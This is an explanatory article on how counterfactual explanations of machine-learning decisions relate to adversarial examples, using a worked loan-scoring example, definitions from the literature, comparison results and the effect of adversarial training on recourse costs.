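# Counterfactual explanations and adversarial robustness: how they are linked, and whether explainers can resist manipulation

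## Counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples and the meanings of robustness

A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of an input that leads a machine-learning model to a different decision. It is meant to explain the original decision to the person it affects. In the usual example, a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant learns that she would have got the loan with a higher income. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gets the answer wrong, such as a photograph with faintly altered pixels that an image classifier mislabels as an ostrich. Nearly the same search finds both, and researchers disagree about whether they are fundamentally the same thing.

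Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples developed separately, the first in explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of complex models understandable, and the second in computer security. But if tiny, meaningless changes can flip a model's decision, a search for the nearest input that gets a different decision may return one of those changes, which tells the applicant nothing useful. Training the model to ignore tiny changes may move that nearest input further away, or make it look more like a real case. People with a stake in the result may also be able to manipulate the explainer, the procedure that takes a model and an input and returns an explanation.

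### Scores, boundaries and distances

Many classifiers turn the features of an input x into a score f(x), then compare the score with a threshold. The inputs whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary.

A small loan model illustrates most of what follows. It uses two features, income (a) and savings (b), scaled so that one unit of either counts as the same amount of change. The score is 3a + 4b − 10, and the lender approves at 0 or above, so the boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 10. An applicant at (1, 1) scores 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, and the lender refuses her. Real credit models have more features and often a curved boundary, but linear models are common enough in credit scoring that *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) bases its whole analysis on them.

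"Close to the original" needs a measure of distance, and three are standard. For a move from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the l1 norm adds up the changes in all the features, which gives 3. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of 5, or about 2.24. The l-infinity norm is the largest change in any one feature, which is 2. An input's margin is its distance to the nearest point for which the model makes a different decision, so it also depends on the norm.

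### The search for a counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations entered machine learning largely through a legal debate, prompted by the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, over whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Companies objected that their models were too complex or too secret to explain. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, answered that people can use an explanation without seeing inside the model. A lender need only tell a refused applicant that her income was £30,000 and that £45,000 would have got her the loan. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or act to get a better one.

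Their method is usually written as a minimisation over candidate inputs x′:

(f(x′) − s)² + λ d(x, x′)

The first term is the squared gap between the candidate's score and a target score s. The second is the distance d between the candidate and the original input, weighted by λ. For the refused applicant, with s = 0, leaving the input unchanged makes the first term 9 and the second 0. Moving to (2, 1) brings the score to exactly 0, which makes the first term 0 and the second λ. If λ is larger than 9, leaving the input unchanged gives the lower total, and a large enough λ can prevent the search from finding any approval. Even a small λ makes the search stop slightly short of the target, because the squared term is almost flat there while the distance term keeps growing at the same rate.

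Wachter and colleagues dealt with this by placing λ on the prediction term and raising it until the score came close enough. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, and many others place λ on the distance, as in the version above, but the trade-off is the same. On a neural network the objective can have several local minima, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random positions and keep the best result. The other minima are also counterfactuals and can serve as alternative explanations.

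The counterfactual depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what would have given each student an exactly average prediction. One white student, slightly above average, had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With race held fixed, plain squared Euclidean distance gave a counterfactual with a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Grades have a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a drastic fall in grades added little to the distance. After the researchers scaled each feature by its spread, the same student's counterfactual had a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34. As a default, they suggested the l1 norm with each feature divided by its median absolute deviation, a measure of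 typical spread that outliers barely affect. The l1 norm tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes explanations shorter.

### What the applicant needs from it

The cost of a counterfactual is its distance from the original input, which roughly approximates the effort the change would take. A one-unit change in income and a one-unit change in savings may be equal in distance but require quite different amounts of effort from the applicant. If cost and margin are measured in the same norm, no counterfactual for her can have a cost below her margin.

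A proposed counterfactual is valid if it gets the desired decision. The point (2, 1) is valid for the applicant because it scores 0. Over many applicants, validity is the share of proposals that succeed.

A valid proposal can still be useless to her. If the lender's model also used age, the search might propose that she be ten years older. Actionability rules this out by allowing changes only to features a person can alter, and only in directions that are possible for them. Recourse is a change that a person could make to get the decision they want, so it must be actionable, which a counterfactual need not be. Ustun and colleagues write the allowed changes into the search as constraints. Their program then returns either the easiest allowed change or a proof that none exists, in which case that person has no recourse. They point out that this can happen with an accurate and fully transparent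 model if it relies on features that nobody can change.

Plausibility is the degree to which a counterfactual resembles real examples of the class it is meant to reach. In the lending example from *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026), an applicant who follows the advice should end up with a credit profile like those of people who repaid their loans. Realistic inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and researchers call that part the data manifold. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates the tension between plausibility and small changes by drawing two routes to approval, a short one and a longer one that stays close to the training data.

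Faithfulness, which is harder to define, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model has learned. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, define it by analogy with plausibility. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the true distribution of inputs in the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution that the model has learned for that class. Validity doesn't establish faithfulness, since every valid counterfactual agrees with the model's output by construction. The loan model shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. It approves someone with no income and savings of 2.5, because 4 × 2.5 = 10. If hardly any real borrower looks like that, the point is implausible, but the applicant can still learn from it how the model weighs savings.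 An explainer that steered her towards a typical borrower's profile would give more sensible advice but hide that quirk.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a bank customer who could get a loan in two ways. An explanation tells her that she would have been approved with €5,000 more in annual salary and one fewer outstanding loan. The model would also approve her if she claimed on the form to own two more pets than she does. The false claim doesn't change her ability to repay, so that approval would be a mistake.

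Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image, they searched for the smallest change, in the l2 norm, that would make a network assign a label of their choosing. They found changes that were hard to see for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation left none. The harm a change does therefore depends mostly on its direction, and tests with random noise reveal little about the worst case. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the weakness to networks responding largely linearly to their inputs, so that many tiny changes,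 one to each pixel, add up to a large change in the score.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst small changes to its training inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work has adopted:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

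Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is an attack that looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under this worst change. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which takes small steps that increase the loss and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it.

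This protection has limits. Their best network for handwritten digits kept an accuracy of more than 89% against the strongest attacks they tried, but their network for small colour photographs managed only 46%. The guarantee also covers only the norm and the radius ε that the developer chose. For example, a lender who trains a model against small changes in income gets no particular protection against applicants who claim to have pets they don't own.

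### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to the decision but, unlike a counterfactual, does not propose a change. The simplest kind is the gradient, the rate at which the score rises as each feature rises. In the loan model the gradient is (3, 4) for every applicant. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, need only the model's outputs. LIME creates many variants of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results near the original. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among players according to what each adds, averaged over all the orders in which they could join. Suppose the average applicant is at (2, 2), with a score of 4. The refused applicant scores 7 less, and SHAP assigns −3 to her income and −4 to her savings. She can see from these values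 what counted against her, but not how much she would need to save.

### Four properties called "robust"

Researchers in this field use "robust" to mean different things, which has caused trouble. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2021) found that researchers did not agree on what it meant for explanations and also used "sensitivity" and "stability" for overlapping ideas. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, still describe the term as "overloaded". *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) uses it to mean that several different explanation methods agree. Four properties need to be distinguished.

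A model is robust at an input if its decision stays the same under every small change to that input, or equivalently, if the margin there is larger than those changes. Adversarial training aims to produce this kind of robustness.

Explanation stability means that the explanation a person receives changes little when the input changes little. To measure it, *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) adds random noise to an input, recomputes the feature attribution, and averages how far the new attributions diverge from the original, calling the result a robustness score. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) uses the term "continuity" instead, to avoid confusion with model robustness. For counterfactuals, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) state in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* that two similar applicants with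 the same decision should receive similar counterfactuals.

A stable explanation does not guarantee a stable prediction, or the reverse. The loan model's gradient is the same everywhere, so as an explanation it never changes, even for an applicant so close to the boundary that a tiny change would flip the decision. For images, Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe attacks in which an imperceptible change leaves the label "dog" in place but completely changes the explanation.

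Another property is validity after retraining. Suppose the applicant takes a year to raise her income and reaches (2, 1), where the original model would approve her. Meanwhile, the lender has retrained the model, and the new score is 3a + 4b − 11. She now scores −1, so the lender refuses her again. Ganesh and colleagues define a robust counterfactual in this sense as the closest point that a randomly chosen updated model would approve with at least a set probability. Most research on robust counterfactuals addresses this problem, including 18 of the 35 methods in the survey by Jiang and colleagues. However, in experiments on 39 datasets, Ganesh and colleagues found that stricter robustness requirements push everyone towards regions dense with favourable cases, which mostly reflect how the majority behaves, and that this widens existing disparities between groups.

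Validity under imperfect execution means that a counterfactual still works when the person follows it only approximately. For example, the lender's model may stay the same while the applicant reaches (1.9, 1) instead of (2, 1), scores −0.3, and fails. As Jiang and colleagues remark, a counterfactual may prescribe a raise of £5342.04, and few employees can arrange exactly that amount. One measure of the problem, the invalidation rate, is the expected share of slightly inaccurate attempts that miss the desired decision. Retraining can also leave the person on the wrong side of the boundary, but Jiang and colleagues report a result showing that, at least for linear models, protection against one problem does not in general protect against the other.

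### Who might manipulate an explanation

Noise and retraining are accidents. Other changes are deliberate, and three parties are in a position to make them.

Whoever supplies the input, such as the applicant or a broker who fills in the form for her, can alter it. The alteration may be meant to change the decision, like the invented pets, or to change only the explanation, as in the attacks on images of dogs.

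A model's owner can alter it. Mishra and colleagues consider this especially relevant to finance, because a dishonest firm could show auditors a substitute model that is about as accurate as the original but whose explanations hide its bias.

Someone who wants to manipulate explanations may not need to alter anything if they can choose which explanation to show. The refused applicant has many valid counterfactuals. She could raise her income to reach (2, 1), or raise her savings to reach (1, 2), which scores 1. A lender that sells savings accounts might prefer to mention the second, and the explanation would still be true. Feature attributions leave similar room for choice, because someone must choose the settings for methods such as LIME, and those settings can change the result. In the law-school experiment, the counterfactuals for black students included a change of race, which is evidence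 that race affected their predictions. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. A firm could therefore hide the influence of race by showing only counterfactuals that leave it unchanged, without saying anything false. The lender often owns the model and also picks the explanation, so the applicant has to trust it on both.

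## Whether a counterfactual explanation is an adversarial example

DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier give it a different label. Searching for a counterfactual explanation of a loan decision is the same task, with a loan application in place of the image. When Wachter and colleagues proposed their method for generating counterfactual explanations, they called what DeepFool finds "a counterfactual by a different name". They welcomed the overlap because researchers who study attacks had already found efficient ways to run such searches on very large networks.

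The remark can be read as two claims: that the same algorithm finds both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, and that the two are the same thing. These claims need separate evidence because the first could be true and the second false. One algorithm can find different kinds of things, as a metal detector finds both coins and landmines.

### Distance, realism and meaning

Wachter and colleagues did see differences between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. Attacks on images mostly make small changes to many pixels, whereas people need explanations that change only a few features. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. Using a term from the philosophy of counterfactuals, they argued that an explanation should describe a "possible world" as well as a near one. They thought counterfactuals would not reliably explain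 decisions about images until researchers could better describe realistic images.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept neither difference. They write both searches as a single problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ differs from the model's label for x

Here f outputs a label rather than a score. The choice of distance d affects which input the search returns, but not the form of the problem. They answer the point about distance by citing an attack by Su and colleagues that alters one pixel, which is usually enough to make a network give a wrong label. This change involves the fewest possible features and is visible to people, but it explains nothing. They answer the point about realism by noting that some attacks still work after someone prints the altered image and photographs it with a poor camera.

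The second reply is weaker. A printed image exists, but it may still be unlike anything the model was trained on, which seems to be what worried Wachter and colleagues. Browne and Swift concede that such specific noise is unlikely to arise by chance.

Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the features mean to people. People already reason with income and grade average, so a counterfactual about them is informative even when it is objectionable. If a hiring explanation cites race, for example, the candidate learns why she should contest the decision. The redness of one pixel is not meaningful to people in this way. To explain an image classifier, Browne and Swift would look for meaning inside the network. In their invented example, a picture would have been labelled "car" instead of "building" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been active at 0.87 instead of 0.32. They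 admit that real neurons are often less tidy, such as one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

Freiesleben raises two objections. First, some researchers have produced seemingly meaningful counterfactuals for images without using such internal concepts. Second, researchers who attack models of tabular data, where each feature has a name, have designed new methods, although on Browne and Swift's view they could have used existing counterfactual methods. The first objection has some force, but the second has less, since people often build tools they could have borrowed. His example of the bank customer who invents two pets is a stronger objection. Everyone understands what a pet is, but the approval she gets by inventing them is still a mistake, so meaningful features don't rule out adversarial examples.

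### Differences of purpose

Another view is that people want different things from the two. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning*, a review by Verma and colleagues, says the terms are not interchangeable even though the optimisation problems are similar. An attacker wants a change that nobody notices, and often a confident error well beyond the decision boundary. Someone seeking an explanation wants few changes, and may want them to be actionable and to stay near the data manifold, which attackers rarely consider. The review notes one exception, the single-pixel attack.

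*Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues, 2018) draws a similar distinction: adversarial examples are designed to flip a decision, while counterfactuals inform people how their record would have to change. Freiesleben restates this as a contrast between informing people of the changes and hiding the changes from them, which goes further than the paper's own wording. For people whose loans were approved, the paper also computes the nearest counterfactual that would be refused and presents it as a safety margin, which answers the question "How much was I accepted by?" This use hardly resembles an attack, since few applicants would want to trick a lender into refusing them.

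But people can use the same input for different purposes. A bank could truthfully tell the refused customer that its model would have approved her if she had two more pets. This explanation would be informative, but she could also use it to lie on her next application. Freiesleben adds that an attacker may want realistic inputs because they are harder to detect, so even the technical requirements for explanations and attacks can coincide. He thinks a definition should hold whatever the user intends. The accounts based on purpose describe how the two research communities usually behave, but they don't determine whether a given input is a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example.

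### Freiesleben's definitions

Freiesleben starts from a model f that assigns labels, an original input x and a distance d, and defines five terms.

- An input x′ is an alternative to x if f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- It is an ε-alternative if, in addition, d(x′, x) < ε.
- It is a counterfactual if it is an alternative and no other alternative is closer to x.
- It is misclassified if f(x′) differs from the true label of x′, which is often a label that human experts have given.
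- It is adversarial if it is an ε-alternative and misclassified.

The small loan model approves an applicant when 3a + 4b − 10 is at least 0, so it refuses the applicant at (1, 1). Under the l1 norm, her nearest approved point is (1, 1.75), where she has saved 0.75 more. The point (2, 1), at a distance of 1, is also approved. It is strictly an alternative rather than a counterfactual because it isn't the nearest, although many researchers would call it a counterfactual. Whether either point is adversarial depends on whether a person with that income and those savings would repay, which can't be determined from the score alone.

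A single search could return either of the bank customer's two routes to a loan, but the true label distinguishes them. A higher salary would make her a better risk, so the bank would probably be right to approve her. Claiming pets she doesn't have would not make her a better risk, so if the bank was right to refuse her before, it would be wrong to approve her now.

He argues that the two cannot be the same thing, because a perfect classifier, one that gives the true label to every input that has one, would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. An adversarial example must be misclassified, since an altered input that the model gets right is of no use for an attack, and the perfect classifier never misclassifies anything. But it still gives different labels to different inputs, so for an image of a 3 the search will find a nearby image with another label, perhaps a 9 that looks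 much like the 3. That image is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example because it really is a 9.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mainly on the first step. If every small change that flips a decision counts as "adversarial", then even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples, at the boundary between 3s and 9s. The argument also doesn't settle what happens with inputs that have no true label. The closest input to a 3 that the classifier labels differently might be a smudge that nobody would call a digit. Under Freiesleben's definitions, the smudge is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example. It would still be a poor explanation, so even a perfect classifier may not have useful counterfactuals.

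*FOCUS* (2019), which introduces a counterfactual search for models built from many decision trees, also defines adversarial examples by error, as counterfactuals whose new prediction is incorrect.

Freiesleben's second criterion is closeness. A counterfactual must be as close to the original input as possible, while an adversarial input need only be close enough. An attacker may prefer to move further from the original, since inputs well past the decision boundary tend to fool other models too. A counterfactual that changes more than necessary can mislead. Suppose a slightly higher salary would get a woman her loan, but the bank instead shows her a man with that higher salary. The bank would approve him, but the explanation makes gender look like a cause of her refusal when it played no part.

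He ranks this criterion below misclassification because an alternative that is near but not nearest may still be a relevant explanation, whereas an altered input that the model classifies correctly is not an attack.

Under Freiesleben's strict definitions, adversarial examples and counterfactuals overlap, but neither category contains the other. A counterfactual must be the nearest alternative, so a misclassified input that is near but not nearest is adversarial but not a counterfactual. Altmeyer and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Training*, summarise Freiesleben as showing that adversarial examples are a subset of counterfactuals, which holds only if "counterfactual" covers every nearby alternative.

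Browne and Swift started from the puzzle of why the same search usually produces nonsense for images and sensible advice for loans. Freiesleben attributes the difference to where the training data lie. Images have so many pixels that the training examples fill a tiny part of the input space, and examples of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to fall in a region without training data, where the model is often wrong. A loan model has fewer features, with simpler relations between them. Distances that favour changing only a few features tend to preserve those relations, and many methods add constraints that keep the result near real cases. He leaves open, as an empirical question, whether a better distance measure for images would produce fewer adversarial examples.

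### Cases that strain the definitions

An input with no true label cannot be misclassified, so it can never be adversarial in Freiesleben's sense. He allows that some inputs have no true label, either because experts disagree about them or because they are unrealistic. A remark by Browne and Swift would extend this to whole fields. They argue that when an institution uses a model to decide about loans, jobs or bail, the prediction determines the social reality, and there is no independent truth. If so, no lending decision could be a misclassification, and even the invented pets would not make an adversarial example.

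That seems too strong for loans, where borrowers either repay or default. But the lender learns the outcome only for the people it approves, so the true label has to be estimated for a refused applicant, and even more so for a hypothetical one at (1, 1.75). For a job or a university place, it may be unclear even what the label should measure.

A second difficulty arises when the model was wrong about the original input. Suppose it classifies a handwritten 3 as an 8, and a change too slight to see makes it classify the image as a 3. The new image may be the closest one that the model classifies differently, so it can qualify as a counterfactual. It isn't adversarial, because the model's new answer is right. Yet the change is meaningless noise of the kind that would count as an attack on a correctly classified image, and it explains just as little. Freiesleben's definitions sort inputs by whether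 the model's new answer is right, not by whether the change makes sense to a person.

The same thing can happen to an applicant who was wrongly refused. Suppose the woman at (1, 1) would have repaid. She would presumably also repay with more savings, so the approval at (1, 1.75) is correct and can't be adversarial. The explanation is true of the model, but it misleads her if she reads it as a verdict on her finances, and she would do better to contest the decision than to start saving. If she instead falsely claims to have two pets, she deceives the bank, but it lends to someone who will repay, so by the definition her application is still not an adversarial example.

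Now suppose that she would have defaulted, and that saving a little more would not change this. The lender was right to refuse her, and approving her at (1, 1.75) would be a mistake. That point is then both her counterfactual and an adversarial example, even if she follows the advice and actually saves the money.

Lies about relevant features fall outside the definition too. If an applicant claims a salary she doesn't earn, the model correctly classifies the record it receives as that of a good borrower. The lender has been cheated by the false information on the form, and a better model would not have helped. The definition covers only the model's errors, which are just some of the ways an applicant can get a loan she should not have.

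### Defining adversarial examples by size

Altmeyer and colleagues explicitly take a different approach, counting a point as an adversarial example if no single feature has changed by more than a limit ε. Their training method searches for a counterfactual in small steps and uses the most strongly altered point along the way that meets this condition. A point can qualify before the model's decision flips, and its true label need not be known. They cite Szegedy and colleagues, who originally described adversarial examples as imperceptible, non-random changes.

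The approved point closest to the refused applicant in straight-line distance is (1.36, 1.48). It is within the limit when ε is 0.5, because both features change by less than that, but not when ε is 0.4, because her savings rise by 0.48. Whether she would repay makes no difference to this test, but under Freiesleben's definition it would decide whether a point that is near enough counts as an adversarial example.

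The two definitions cover the same inputs if the model was right about the original and no change within the limit can alter the true label, because every small change that flips the decision then produces an error. The second condition is a safe assumption for photographs and changes too slight to see, and ordinary adversarial training relies on it as well. It is less safe in lending, where some applicants are always close to the point at which a little more income makes the difference between default and repayment, and a model should change its decision there.

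If adversarial examples are defined by the size of the change to the input, a developer can compute them for any input. However, the model classifies some of these examples correctly, and training against them may teach it to ignore differences that matter. Defining adversarial examples by the model's error avoids this problem, but requires knowing the correct label for people and images that may not exist. Under that definition, an auditor who can only query the model could find every counterfactual and still not know which were adversarial.

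### When the algorithms coincide

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) examined the algorithms researchers use rather than definitions. They paired the method of Wachter and colleagues with two attacks, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner, and paired C-CHVAE, another counterfactual method, with the "natural adversarial example" (NAE) attack. Both C-CHVAE and NAE use a generative model, which learns to produce realistic inputs from a compact internal code, and search among these codes to keep the results close to realistic data.

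For the first two pairs the analysis assumes a linear score, f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weights of the features and f now stands for the score. A neural network can be approximated in this way near a given input. With squared straight-line distance, the Wachter objective has an exact solution. The change it recommends is

δ = (s − f(x)) w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

where s is the target score and λ the weight on distance. DeepFool's change is −f(x) w / ‖w‖². Both move the input in the direction of w, and if s is 0 they become identical as λ shrinks towards 0. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the distance plus c times a penalty that disappears once the decision flips. Its change is c·w, which matches when c = (s − f(x)) / ‖w‖². With s at 0, any larger c should give the same result, since the penalty is already zero at the boundary and going further only adds distance.

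In the loan model, w is (3, 4), ‖w‖² is 25 and the refused applicant scores −3. DeepFool moves her by (0.36, 0.48) to the boundary point (1.36, 1.48), a distance of 0.6. With λ = 5, the Wachter method moves her by (0.3, 0.4), so her score rises to −0.5 and she is still refused. The two solutions are 0.1 apart, and the gap closes as λ falls.

In a preprint of the same paper, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) said the match was exact at a fixed value of λ. In the loan model, that value would be about 1.04 and leave the applicant at −0.12, still short of approval. The published version uses the limit instead.

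The match also depends on using the same distance. Wachter and colleagues recommended a version of the l1 norm, under which the applicant's nearest approval is (1, 1.75). This point is 0.45 away from DeepFool's answer and requires her to change one feature instead of two. Wachter and colleagues' remark about distance functions is therefore more defensible than Browne and Swift allowed.

When the settings don't match, Pawelczyk and colleagues bound how far apart the solutions can be. For the Wachter method and DeepFool, the distance is at most

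‖ ((s − f(x))/λ) (I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) + (f(x)/‖w‖²) I ‖ · ‖w‖

where I is the identity matrix and wwᵀ is the matrix of products of the weights. The bound for the Carlini–Wagner attack has −c in place of f(x)/‖w‖². They observe that it is smaller for inputs near the decision boundary, where f(x) is close to s.

The bound is correct but can be very loose. For the loan applicant with λ = 5, the bound is 2.4, while the true gap between the solutions is 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the gap shrinks to about 0.002, but the bound rises to about 149. The bound is loose because the matrix norm allows for the worst possible direction, while both methods move in the direction of w. The exact formulas are therefore much better evidence of similarity than the bound.

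C-CHVAE and NAE solve the same problem if they share a generative model and C-CHVAE doesn't hold any features fixed, as it normally would with age or sex. Their solutions differ by at most L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the distances the two searches moved from the original input's code, and L limits how quickly the generated input can change as the code changes. This bound follows from the triangle inequality. It shows that neither solution is far from the original input, but not that the solutions resemble each other, because two solutions in opposite directions from the original could satisfy it.

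The preprint's experiments used three datasets: Adult (income data on 48,842 people), COMPAS (10,000 defendants considered for bail) and German Credit (1,000 loan applications). Pawelczyk and colleagues took people with an unfavourable prediction from a logistic regression or a small neural network, and computed counterfactuals and adversarial examples that would make the prediction favourable. No solution violated the bounds. They then compared the recommended changes by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The averages for the neural networks on two of the datasets were as follows.

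| Counterfactual method | Attack | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Wachter | DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Wachter | NAE | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE | Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| C-CHVAE | DeepFool | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| C-CHVAE | NAE | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Whether a search stays near realistic data predicts its result far better than whether it is called an "explanation" or an "attack". C-CHVAE agrees almost perfectly with its counterpart among the attacks, NAE, while the Wachter method agrees more closely with two other attacks than with NAE. On German Credit, C-CHVAE's agreement with NAE was also 0.99 for both kinds of model, but its agreement with the other attacks was only between 0.52 and 0.72.

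Some of this agreement comes from the set-up. The researchers gave C-CHVAE and NAE the same generative model, used straight-line distance throughout, and let every method change every feature, including ones no applicant could change. These choices make the comparison of algorithms fair, but they remove much of what Verma and colleagues say distinguishes an explanation from an adversarial example. A lender that fixed age and sex and preferred changes to one or two features would probably see less agreement.

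The results are good evidence that the same algorithms can find counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, at least for tabular data, but not that the two are the same thing, because none of the comparisons uses the true label of the altered input. The neural network for German Credit was right about only 72% of cases, so some of the refusals that these "attacks" overturned were probably mistakes, and overturning those would have corrected the model's errors. Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. By Freiesleben's definition, they are doing so only when the person who follows the explanation should still have been refused.

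## Whether robust models need larger counterfactuals

If the same search can find both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, a defence against adversarial examples should also affect counterfactual explanations. Suppose a bank trains its model to ignore small changes, so that nobody can get a loan by adjusting a few numbers on the form. The model will also ignore small changes an honest applicant makes to her finances, so she will have to change more to get a loan. This is simple to prove for the closest possible counterfactual, but the counterfactuals people actually receive also depend on what they can change and how well the search works.

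### The margin is the lowest possible cost

The margin at an input x is the distance from x to the nearest input for which the model makes a different decision. Every counterfactual is such an input, and if nothing else restricts the search, every such input is a possible counterfactual. The distance from x to the closest counterfactual therefore equals the margin. If the model is robust at x within a radius r, every counterfactual is farther than r from x. Conversely, a counterfactual at a distance of 0.6 proves that the model is not robust at x within 0.6.

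If a model has more than two outcomes, such as several interest rates, the outcome a person wants may be further away than the nearest different one, so the margin is only a lower limit on how far she must move. Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023) point out in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* that a model robust within ε rules out recourse that requires a change smaller than ε.

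The loan model's score is 3a + 4b − 10, so the applicant at (1, 1) needs 3 more points. Her margin depends on how much a change of a given size can raise the score. Under the l-infinity norm, a change of size 1 can raise both features by 1, which adds 7 points. Under the l2 norm, the best change of size 1 is in the direction (3, 4) and adds 5 points. Under the l1 norm, the best change of size 1 goes entirely into savings and adds 4 points.

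| Distance | Points gained per unit | Margin and lowest cost | Closest approved point |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 7 | 3/7, about 0.43 | (1.43, 1.43) |
| l2 | 5 | 3/5 = 0.6 | (1.36, 1.48) |
| l1 | 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | (1, 1.75) |

### Where cost and margin come apart

The proof requires robustness and cost to be measured with the same distance, but researchers often use different ones. Krishna and colleagues, for example, analyse adversarial training under the l-infinity norm but measure cost in the l2 norm. This mismatch can change the result. Suppose the lender switches to a model that ignores savings and has the score 5a − 8. The applicant still scores −3, but her margin is now 3/5 under every norm. Her l-infinity margin has risen from 0.43 to 0.6, so the model is more robust in that sense. Her l2 cost hasn't changed, and her l1 cost has fallen from 0.75 to 0.6.

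Adversarial training can favour such a replacement. Krishna and colleagues show in their appendix that, for a linear model, the worst l-infinity change of size ε lowers the correct label's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 7 for the first model and 5 for the second, so the second model's score falls less.

Restricting which features a person can change can also put the nearest counterfactual farther away than the margin, but never closer, because restrictions only remove candidates from A. If the applicant can't change her savings, she must raise her income by 1 to reach (2, 1), a change of size 1 under all three norms. A model may therefore be far from robust and still require her to make a large change.

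The reverse case is more encouraging for a lender. Suppose the model also gives a weight of 12 to the number of pets applicants claim to own, suitably scaled, and that the applicant has none. Her score is still −3, but her l2 margin is only 3/13, or about 0.23, because the weight vector (3, 4, 12) has length 13. If retraining removes the weight on pets, her margin rises to 0.6. The model is then much harder to cheat, but her shortest honest route to approval, through income and savings alone, is still 0.6, as it was before retraining.

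Demands on the counterfactual, such as plausibility, can also raise the cost but never lower it, for the same reason. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) found that all the methods it tested that look for counterfactuals robust to disturbances produced higher-cost counterfactuals than a method that minimises cost alone. But these methods make the counterfactual robust, not the model, so the result doesn't show what happens to cost when a lender makes the model robust.

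A search may stop at a local optimum and return a counterfactual that is further away than necessary, so the distance an experiment reports is only an upper limit on the true minimum. If the reported distances are larger for a robust model than for an ordinary one, the robust model's nearest counterfactuals may really be further away, or the search may be worse at finding them.

### Whose margins grow

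Adversarial training uses the correct label of each training case, whatever the model currently decides. With ε at 0.1, the worst change to an applicant's record moves the loan model's score by 0.7. If the applicant at (1, 1) would default, the model is right by 3 points, but adversarial training treats it as right by only 2.3 and so pushes her score down harder. If she would repay, the model is wrong by 3 points, and adversarial training treats it as wrong by 3.7 and pushes her score up, towards approval. Adversarial training therefore pushes the boundary closer to a wrongly refused person in the training data.

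A new applicant gets no such help, because nobody knows yet whether she will repay. The size of her counterfactual depends on the training cases around her. If most people with similar records defaulted, the boundary will tend to move away from them and from her, even if she would have repaid.

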